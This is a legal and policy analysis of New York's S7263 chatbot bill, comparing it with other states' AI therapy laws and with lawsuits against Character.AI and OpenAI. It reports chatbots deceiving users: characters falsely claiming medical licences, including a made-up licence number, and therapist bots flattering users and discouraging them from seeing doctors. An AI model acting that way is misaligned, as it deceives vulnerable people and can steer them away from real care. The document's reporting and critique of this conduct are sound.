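In a November 2026 study, researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which all have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

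None of these later tests repeats the Oxford design with a current model, ordinary users and a control group. Better models may have closed much of the gap that Bean and colleagues found.

### Therapy chatbots

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for that purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by about 51% on average and symptoms of anxiety by about 31%, larger improvements than in the waiting-list group. Comparison with a waiting list cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting attention. Staff also monitored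 the conversations for safety, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of an unsupervised character on a companion app.

The February bill could have applied to Therabot, even if it works well, because the chatbot treats depression, which is a psychologist's work.

Therapist characters on companion apps have performed poorly in tests. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, held one open-ended conversation with each of five popular "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. Several encouraged a negative view of medical professionals, according to Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), which also mentions excessive flattery. Five conversations held by consumer advocates can't show how common this is, but discouraging a person in distress from seeing a doctor is harmful whether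 or not the chatbot claims to be licensed.

General chatbots have also had trouble with crises. The Mount Sinai team gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. All 16 responses included a banner with a crisis line, but none did when the team added normal laboratory results to the same description. In further scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did. New York's 2025 budget law requires operators of companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, and these results suggest that such detection can be unreliable.

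### Legal help

Research on legal chatbots has focused on tools for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions. Although the products draw on databases of real cases, they gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The team ran the tests in 2024, and the products have changed since. The questions were also ones a legal researcher would ask, so the rates cannot be applied to a tenant who asks how to answer an eviction petition.

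Court filings have regularly cited cases that chatbots invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who collects rulings on such filings worldwide, had recorded hundreds by the end of 2025, many of them involving people without lawyers. The collection shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many people filed papers written with a chatbot and had no trouble. It also omits people who lost because a chatbot overlooked a defence, since judges have no reason to mention an argument that nobody made.

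*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 288 lay participants in total, that compared legal advice from a language model with advice from lawyers. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, but those who knew the source showed no such preference. The experiments did not measure whether the advice was right or how a case turned out.

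The other evidence from New York comes from individual tests of chatbots, such as the city's own and Roxanne. If tenants describe their problems as incompletely as the Oxford participants described their symptoms, even a legal chatbot that is accurate about the law will often miss the fact that decides the case, such as whether an apartment is rent-stabilised. An experiment in housing court could test this by following tenants with and without a chatbot until their cases end.

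### Disclaimers and false licences

The Business Council proposed a safe harbor that depended partly on disclosure and referral to a professional. Two studies are relevant to how much operators would have to do to qualify for it.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. The share of answers explicitly stating that the model was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. None of the answers from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 included such a disclaimer. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%, although mistakes there can do serious harm.

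The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers accessed the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warning an app displays beside the conversation. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a warning, because it doesn't address the chatbot's own limits.

*Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, but only 14% included a statement such as "I am not a doctor". When it came from a clinician, the figures were 66% and 6%. The 14% doesn't show that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because the two studies asked different questions and counted somewhat different statements. Under the Business Council's proposal, nearly every answer to a patient or caregiver, including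 the bad ones, would already meet the condition about referring users to a professional.

The effect of these notices on what people do is much less certain. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tests different ways of describing risk, but its participants read prepared conversations and rate their trust and confidence, so it cannot show what a sick person would do. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, and only twelve had checked it elsewhere. Both shares were lower than for search engines. The numbers are small, and the survey did not test the effect of a warning.

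People also seem to overrate their ability to judge the answers. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten lay people rated all three about the same. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Fifteen raters is a small sample, but the Oxford participants had similar trouble picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

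The 2025 tests by 404 Media and the consumer groups did not measure how often ordinary users encounter a chatbot that falsely claims to be licensed. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that a character had given a fake licence number, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026).

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) helps explain how the claims arise. Models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions did so much less often when the instructions gave them a professional role. A model that acknowledged it in one role did not always do so in another. When a model played a neurosurgeon, telling it that it could describe itself truthfully made it disclose being AI much more often than telling it to be honest in general. This matters for the word "permit" in the February bill, because an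 operator that assigns a professional role and leaves out an instruction known to help would have difficulty arguing that it could not have prevented the claim.

None of these studies measures how much harm a false licence adds to bad advice. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice and have the chatbot claim a licence to only one of them. In the legal advice experiments, lawyers' advice did better against the model's once people knew which was which, so a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a lawyer might benefit in the same way. The best-measured errors, in Oxford and at Mount Sinai, came from chatbots tested as assistants, not as characters posing as doctors. The February version of S7263 could have covered some of those errors, along with much correct advice. S7263-A would cover them only if the chatbot also impersonated a professional.

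## 2025 and 2026: other states' laws and the first lawsuits

Like Gonzalez, legislators in other states could forbid chatbots from claiming a licence or from doing a licensed professional's work. By the end of June 2026, at least ten states had enacted one rule or the other, nearly always for mental health alone, and Nevada had enacted both. That spring, a state medical board and an insurance company sued chatbot companies under existing rules on unlicensed practice.

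### False claims of a licence

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain words and letters suggesting that they may practise medicine, dentistry or another health profession. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, lets licensing boards enforce those restrictions against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a restricted term in its "advertising or functionality". The act also forbids any term implying that a licensed human is providing the system's care, advice, reports or assessments.

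An app that names its chatbot Nurse Kelly, adds the letters RN and shows a photograph of a woman in uniform probably breaks both the rule about human care and the older restriction on the title. An app that advertises an "AI physician" does not suggest that a human is typing, so the rule about human care would not apply, but the title restriction might.

The relevant profession's board can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a character that signs every message as a doctor could produce thousands of violations. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

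AB 489 has no equivalent of S7263's "substantive response", so a court applying it does not have to decide what an unlicensed person could lawfully have said. A chatbot can diagnose a rash without violating AB 489 if it doesn't use a title or imply that a human expert is present. The act also does not cover lawyers, engineers or architects. But it applies to developers as well as the businesses that deploy their systems, so a clinic's software supplier could not rely on an exclusion like the one in S7263.

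The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489* (2025) says the bill clarifies that existing restrictions apply to AI companies, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) notes that existing law explicitly covered only misrepresenting individuals or corporations as medical providers, which left doubt about whether it covered a fictional character. The digest printed with the final act says the bill expands existing crimes. The same doubt about fictional characters gave New York's legislators a reason to want explicit wording in S7263.

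Tennessee's SB 1580, which Governor Bill Lee signed on 1 April 2026, is shorter and covers only mental health. According to Healthcare Law Insights, the law bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. A violation is an unfair or deceptive practice under state consumer law and carries a civil penalty of $5,000. Private individuals can also sue.

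By that account, the law forbids false statements by the company itself. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) instead describes a law that stops AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed. The difference matters for an app like Character.AI, where a character may invent a licence number in a chat even if the company's advertising makes no false claims. To win, a plaintiff might have to persuade a court that the chatbot's statements count as the company's representations to the public.

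Tennessee legislators also considered a much harsher bill, HB 1455. It would have made it a class A felony to train an AI to act as a licensed mental health professional, and injured people could have claimed $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss. S7263 was milder and limited claims to actual damages.

Idaho's S1297 and Nebraska's LB 525 are general chatbot safety laws, mostly about minors and suicidal users, and each has one sentence on chatbots that claim to provide professional care. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), an operator may not "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) has the same wording.

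It is hard to see whom that sentence would apply to. In 2025, for example, Character.AI's model invented a North Carolina licence that nobody had programmed. A character calling itself a psychologist also doesn't show what the service was designed for. And both acts exclude chatbots "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic", so the maker of an app only about depression could try to use that exclusion.

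Only the attorney general can enforce the act in Idaho and in Nebraska. Penalties are $1,000 a violation in Idaho and at least $1,000 in Nebraska, up to $500,000 for each operator, although in Idaho the operator pays actual damages if they are higher. Nebraska's attorney general can also recover actual damages on behalf of an injured person, which New York could adopt as a compromise between public enforcement and private lawsuits.

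### Therapy reserved for licensed people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any individual or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". A chatbot's operator can break this rule even if the chatbot never claims to be a therapist, so the act is close to the February version of S7263, but it covers only therapy. It became law on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025).

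The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad enough that it could cover a meditation app, but the act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

The act is harder to apply to general assistants. If a user describes a panic attack to ChatGPT and gets a breathing exercise in reply, OpenAI could reasonably call the answer self-help. That description would be harder to defend after six weeks of nightly conversations about the user's moods and marriage. The act gives no test for when self-help becomes therapy, and a New York court would have had the same problem with S7263.

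Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and similar support, with the client's written consent if it involves recording or transcribing a session. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or write treatment plans without their review and approval. They also may not let it engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, even if they read the transcript afterward. Such communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress.

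The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act gives users no right to sue. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so read literally, the act bars psychiatrists from offering therapy. The drafters presumably meant only to avoid regulating doctors' use of AI.

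Nevada's governor had signed a similar law, AB 406, on 5 June 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars a company from stating, or knowingly programming its AI to state, that the system can provide professional mental health care, or that a chatbot is a therapist, a psychiatrist or a doctor. Unlike in Idaho, an implicit claim is enough to violate the law. The company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as mental health practice "if provided by a natural person". The civil penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. A separate section bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

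Nevada's law, enacted more than eight months before the New York committee vote, uses the same hypothetical natural person that Oliver Roberts considered unworkable in S7263. Nevada's version is easier to apply because the phrase "specifically programmed" focuses a court on what the company built. It probably wouldn't cover a general assistant that drifts into something like therapy. S7263 could have covered that too, because it used the word "permit".

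Four more states passed laws on AI and therapy in 2026. According to Orrick's summary, Maine's LD 2082 resembles the Illinois act, with exceptions for approved research and for tools that federal health agencies have authorised. A violation may count as an unfair trade practice.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the Illinois ban almost word for word. The state's health and human services office may write regulations and investigate companies that offer AI therapy, but the act mentions penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, not for violating the ban.

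Vermont's ban depends on a more demanding definition. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as those delivered through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and it defines a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. The operator of a chatbot that consoles a user for months could argue that the chatbot never made a therapeutic decision. If that argument fails, both the attorney general and private parties can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

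The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) limits how licensed therapists may use AI and what anyone may claim about it. Wording in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" may not imply that its output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services. The wording also may not represent that the system provides psychotherapy. A company that offered support for depression without making such claims would seem to comply with this act, though the state's older licensing law might still apply to it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) overstates the act by describing it as a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots.

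Because Colorado's rule refers to "outputs", it is better suited than Tennessee's or California's to cases where a model invents a licence number during a chat. The act also forbids wording that would lead a reasonable user to expect the same confidentiality as with a therapist. Consumer groups had found characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform promising confidentiality in 2025, but S7263 did not mention such promises.

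### What counts as supervision

The Business Council of New York State asked for an exemption from S7263 for AI that professionals use or directly supervise, but it did not define supervision. The therapy laws contain several possible definitions, which could be applied to a clinic whose chatbot talks to a client about her panic attacks at midnight and suggests how to handle the next one.

Illinois bars therapists from having a chatbot talk to clients in therapy. Colorado's act permits it only if the therapist takes part in the conversation in real time, so reading it afterwards does not count. Vermont's act allows mental health professionals to use AI tools that comply with the federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services. It does not specify whether someone must approve each conversation or whether approving the program once is enough. In Rhode Island, the chatbot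 may talk to the client alone if she already has a treatment relationship with the therapist and has consented to it.

The Rhode Island act also divides responsibility between the therapist and the software company. The therapist is responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the company's design, algorithms or outputs. Colorado's act similarly protects therapists when a fault is attributable to the developer or deployer. S7263 gave no such protection to businesses that deploy chatbots.

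Research such as Dartmouth's trial of Therabot needs its own exemption. The 2026 laws in Maine, Vermont, Rhode Island and Colorado all exempt approved research. The Illinois and Nevada acts do not, so a university that repeated the trial in either state would run a legal risk.

Utah is more permissive and allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. That keeps the help available, but it relies on users heeding the disclosures, and there is little evidence that they do.

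### Was New York first?

Gonzalez has promoted S7263 as "first-in-the-nation". The table lists the ten laws in the order they were enacted. California's law covers every licensed health profession, and the other nine cover only mental health.

| Law | Became law | In force | Conduct barred | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 | 5 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Claiming that AI is a therapist or can provide care; offering AI built for therapy | State health division |
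| Illinois HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed person conducts | Professional regulation department |
| California AB 489 | 11 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Using restricted titles; implying that a licensed human is giving the advice | Licensing boards |
| Idaho S1297 | 31 March 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Intentionally programming AI to claim that it is designed for professional care | Attorney general |
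| Tennessee SB 1580 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Representing AI as a qualified professional | Civil penalties and private lawsuits |
| Maine LD 2082 | 13 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | Unfair trade practices law; licensing boards |
| Nebraska LB 525 | 14 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Same as Idaho | Attorney general |
| Colorado HB26-1195 | 3 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Implying that AI output is a therapist's; unsupervised use by therapists | Consumer protection law; licensing boards |
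| Vermont H.816 | 17 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 | Offering mental health services that no professional provides | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | 22 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 | Offering therapy that no licensed person conducts | Health and human services office |

Idaho's date comes from BillTrack50 (2026) and Maine's from the status page for the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date in Rhode Island, but Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) shows that this date belongs to the state's separate law on companion chatbots.

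None of the ten was law when Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. Three were in force when her committee approved it the following February, and governors had signed four more by the May amendment. New York would therefore not have been the first state to penalise companies whose chatbots pose as therapists, or the first to judge a chatbot's service by the legal consequences if a person had provided it.

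The phrase is easier to defend if it refers to the bill's scope. None of the ten laws covers lawyers, engineers or architects, and none of the three that preceded the committee vote gives an injured user a right to sue. But S7263 has not passed, and several of the narrower laws are already in force.

### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026, without waiting for a chatbot law, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what happened when one of the department's investigators opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry".

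The search produced many characters, and he chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that it technically could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

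Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry. The investigator asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania. It said yes, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure counts interactions, not people, and is far lower than the 46 million that consumer groups reported for Character.AI's most popular therapist in 2025. Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania licence only after the investigator asked about the state, so the complaint does not show how many ordinary users received a false licence number. But anyone who found the character could see that it was described as a doctor.

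The complaint's single count alleges that the company violates Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act by allowing a character to present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. The act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it or "hold forth as authorized" to do so. The state asks the court to order the company to stop and does not ask for money. The Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continued.

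Character Technologies relies on the same disclaimers it cited in 2025. According to Dechert, it argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defense against a user seeking damages, but it is weaker against a licensing board, because under the Pennsylvania act the state can get an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt. The state may find it harder to show that the company held itself out as a doctor, since a user created Emilie and a language model wrote the replies.

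New York officials could bring a case much like Pennsylvania's under the Education Law's existing ban on holding oneself out as a licensed professional, so the Pennsylvania suit weakens the argument that the state needs S7263 to act against chatbots that pose as doctors. A new statute could still settle in advance whether an operator is responsible for what its chatbot claims to be, as California's legislators did. The February version would also have compensated injured users, which an injunction does not.

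Governor Josh Shapiro seems to have thought the old law was enough to deal with chatbots that claim professional licences. In his 2026–27 budget proposal, he asked Pennsylvania's legislators for four new rules on companion chatbots, covering age verification and parental consent, children's mentions of self-harm or violence, reminders that no human is present, and sexual or violent content featuring children. None of them dealt with professional licences. His administration set up a complaints process and a 12-member task force to apply existing law to those cases.

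White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reported in June that chatbots on five websites still claimed, when prompted, to be licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania, even though the state had already sued another company. A new statute would also have to be enforced to stop them. But a penalty for each violation gives a company a reason to look for false claims before an investigator does, whereas the Pennsylvania petition asks only that the company stop.

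### Nippon Life and the reopened settlement

The other lawsuit concerns advice from a general assistant. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, a week after the New York committee vote. The company alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim against Nippon for disability benefits. She later suspected that errors had affected the settlement and asked her lawyer to reopen the case. He replied that she had signed away any further claims and that the court had dismissed the case for good. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT answered that she was.

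Dela Torre dismissed her lawyer and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. She then used it to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT again to bring a new lawsuit against Nippon.

Nippon makes three claims: that ChatGPT practised law without authorisation, induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, and helped her abuse the court's procedures (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). Nippon says this caused it significant financial harm and damaged its reputation.

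OpenAI first replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", and in May it asked the court to dismiss the case. In its filing, quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses legal knowledge or skill. It also argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

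S7263's hypothetical was designed to defeat the argument that ChatGPT is not a person. Pierga poses the same hypothetical and concludes that a person who had done what ChatGPT did would probably have been practising law. Her test comes from a Minnesota case about when somebody becomes a lawyer's client, so it applies to a chatbot only by analogy. *Dacey* supports a similar conclusion more directly. ChatGPT allegedly assessed a woman's correspondence about a settlement and drafted her motion, which is much closer to advising a particular person than to publishing a book of forms.

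OpenAI's point about self-representation is stronger, and Justice Stevens made a similar one in *Dacey*. Courts can already penalise people who misuse AI when they represent themselves. Pierga mentions a $10,000 penalty that a Missouri appeals court imposed on a self-represented litigant for citing cases an AI had invented, and a $2,900 fine in Michigan. These penalties protect the court and perhaps the opponent, but they fall on the person who trusted the chatbot and do nothing to make its operator improve it.

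The case also illustrates the difficulty with the word "permit". OpenAI's policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, according to Law360's account in the ABA Journal. Under S7263, OpenAI could have cited that policy to show that it had not permitted the answers. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, argues that what matters is what a system is built to refuse, and that OpenAI built one with "no such refusal architecture". If a court agreed, the terms of service would be a poor defence for a company whose product routinely did what they forbade.

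Neither the ABA Journal nor Pierga reports any allegation that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer, so a law against impersonation would not help Nippon. The February version of S7263 might have helped a company in its position. New York's existing law would help less, because neither the Judiciary Law's ban on legal practice by corporations nor the attorney general's power to sue gives an opposing party a claim for its costs.

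It is doubtful whether New York should create such a claim. The February bill did not limit the right to sue to a chatbot's users. A landlord who had paid a lawyer to answer a tenant's AI-drafted motions could have sued the charity that ran the chatbot and argued that he had a claim too. Sateesh Nori had worried that S7263 would deprive tenants of help. If a court had accepted the landlord's argument, tenants' opponents could have used the law to take that help away.

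## May and June 2026: the rewritten bill and the end of the session

In May 2026 the sponsors removed the bill's ban on professional advice and its right to sue, so neither an injured user nor a landlord in a dispute with a tenant who used a chatbot could have sued under it. Assembly Member Zaccaro's first rewrite, A6545-B, appeared on 4 May, six days after the Business Council of New York State asked for a ban aimed at impersonation. Oliver Roberts and Sateesh Nori had made similar complaints in March, so the dates don't show who persuaded the sponsors. A second rewrite, A6545-C, added two protections for operators. On 26 May Gonzalez put the same text into the Senate bill, which became S7263-A.

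The table compares the original bill, in the New York State Senate's text, with the two rewrites.

| | S7263 | A6545-B | A6545-C and S7263-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 April 2025 | 4 May 2026 | 26 May 2026 (Senate) |
| Conduct barred | Answers, advice or actions that would break the licensing laws if they came from a person | Impersonating a practitioner in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it | Same as A6545-B |
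| Operator's part in it | "Permit" | "Permit" | "Knowingly permit" |
| Presumed knowledge that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defence if a user gets round the safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Government bodies | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Who can sue | A person with a loss | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages, plus legal fees if wilful | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $15,000 a day |

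### From advice to impersonation

The New York State Senate's text of A6545-B prohibits an operator from permitting its chatbot to "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" of a covered profession in a manner that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. S7263-A keeps these words. The attorney general would have to prove both that the chatbot posed as a practitioner and that a person posing in the same way would have committed one of the listed crimes or broken the rules on practising law.

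"Actual" covers a chatbot that uses a real doctor's name. "Fictitious" covers an invented doctor, such as "Emilie", the psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit. It also removes the doubt about fictional characters that California's legislators faced in 2025.

Under the rewritten bill, a chatbot's false claim to be a licensed professional would be a violation even if nobody believed it or was harmed. The February text might not have covered a chatbot that called itself a licensed psychologist but offered only sympathy. The comparison with a person still protects ordinary fiction, so a chatbot that plays a surgeon in a hospital drama at the user's request should be allowed, at least until it starts advising on the user's own symptoms.

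Neither rewrite defines "impersonate". An explicit claim to hold a licence clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot impersonates a doctor when it begins an answer with "speaking as a physician", or when only its name suggests the profession. The Education Law gives some guidance on names because it makes using a protected title a misdemeanor. A character called "Psychologist" uses a protected title, but one called "Trauma therapist" may not.

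For lawyers, the bill refers only to the rules against "the practice or appearance as an attorney-at-law". Those words seem to refer to section 478 of the Judiciary Law, which also forbids people to hold themselves out as lawyers. A company whose chatbot claimed to be a lawyer but gave no advice would therefore have only a weak argument that it had neither practiced nor appeared as one.

The sponsors kept the whole list of professions, although the State Bar's committee on artificial intelligence had wanted to begin with fewer. The February text would have covered a chatbot that posed as a physician assistant and diagnosed the user, even though that profession is not on the list. But coverage under the May text depends on whether the chatbot impersonates a practitioner of a covered profession, and a physician assistant is probably not one.

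### Who counts as an operator

S7263 applied to any "government entity" that ran a chatbot. The new definition omits that term and covers any "person, partnership, association, firm, or business entity." A city may count as a "person" in some statutes, but a court would probably treat the deletion as deliberate. New York City's own error-prone chatbot would then be outside the bill. A county hospital could run a chatbot that claims to be a doctor without breaking this law, but a private hospital could not. The new definition also drops "organization" and "institution," but a charity such as Housing Court Answers is presumably still covered as a person or an association.

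The definition grew in another respect, and now includes any member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner of a business "who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot". If "who" refers to the business, an investor with no say over the chatbot counts as an operator. If it refers to the investor, the extra words add little, because the definition already covers anyone who runs a chatbot. S7263-A's knowledge requirement would protect most passive investors under either reading.

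The rewritten bill still excludes developers that license their technology to an operator. It still doesn't make clear whether this exclusion protects OpenAI when the company offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

The bill now takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the state's 2025 law on companion chatbots. The State Bar committee had wanted to delete the list of calculators, spam filters and other ordinary software, and that list is no longer in the bill.

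### What the operator has to know

S7263-A has two provisions on knowledge that seem at first to conflict. One forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" the impersonation. The other provides that an operator "shall be deemed to know" that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a covered profession or appear as a lawyer, so it may seem that the attorney general does not have to prove knowledge at all.

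The two provisions concern different facts, however. The presumption covers the chatbot's legal position, which is that it cannot hold a licence. It stops an operator from arguing that it thought its chatbot could lawfully work as a nurse, or that it had never heard of the nursing rules. It does not establish that the operator knew what the chatbot was telling people. Similarly, a bar owner may have to know the legal drinking age, but that does not prove he knew his barman served a 15-year-old last night.

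The order of the drafts supports this reading. The presumption was already in A6545-B, where the ban did not mention knowledge. If it proved everything that "knowingly" requires, adding that word in A6545-C would have changed nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that give a word no effect. The attorney general could reply that the presumption is worded broadly, applying "for the purposes of establishing a violation", and that the sponsors can't have meant to reward companies that never check their chatbots. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the narrower reading fits the text better.

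On that reading, the state would still have to prove that the operator knew about the impersonation and permitted it. The bill does not say how specific that knowledge must be. An operator may know that a particular character claims a licence, that its therapy characters often do, or only that language models sometimes invent credentials. Any large operator has known the last of these since 2025 at the latest, so if that were enough, "knowingly" would again mean very little. The state would almost never win if it had to show that an employee had read the specific conversation. A court would probably accept proof that the company knew about the character or about a repeated pattern.

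Operators that give their chatbots a professional role would find it hardest to deny knowledge. If a clinic's instructions to the model begin "You are Dr Lane, a dermatologist", the clinic wrote the impersonation itself. A company that hosts thousands of characters could deny knowledge more easily. Character.AI put warnings on characters with professional names, which shows that its software could find them, but not that anyone at the company knew what each one claimed.

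The word "permit" could also be hard to apply. After the four senators' letter of June 2025, Meta could not have denied knowing that its therapist characters invented licences. Its apparent remedy, a scripted denial, did not stop them all. A company that makes a serious effort to stop something and fails has probably not permitted it, but the bill sets no standard for that effort. A court would have to decide whether a scripted reply to one form of the question was a serious enough effort.

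The bill would require the attorney general to run a website for complaints about violations. If the office forwarded a complaint to the operator and the character kept claiming to have a licence, the operator could hardly say it didn't know. Operators would in effect get a warning first, much like the "cure period" that the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) had said the bill lacked. But the first users to meet a false doctor would be unprotected, and companies would have some reason not to look for false claims on their own.

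Even with these limits, S7263-A would demand more of operators than the laws in Idaho and Nebraska, which require intent. In New York, a company would have to act once it knew that its model was making up licences.

### Characters that users create

S7263-A gives the operator a defence if the impersonation results from "a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service or the safeguards" against it. The clearest example is a user who spends an hour getting around a chatbot's restrictions until it calls itself a surgeon, because that user cannot have been fooled. A6545-B had no such defence, so the company might have been liable even then.

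The defence is harder to justify when one user creates a character and another consults it. Suppose somebody publishes "Dr Lane, licensed psychiatrist" on an app whose terms forbid such characters, and a stranger with depression finds it. The company could claim the defence because the creator is "a user" whose breach of the terms resulted in the impersonation, even though the stranger broke no rule.

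The state could answer that the creator ignored the terms rather than circumvented them, since circumventing something means getting around an obstacle. It could add that most people never read terms of service and so don't break them intentionally. A court might accept either answer, but the drafters invited the dispute by mentioning terms of service, where a company can quickly add a prohibition that it never enforces.

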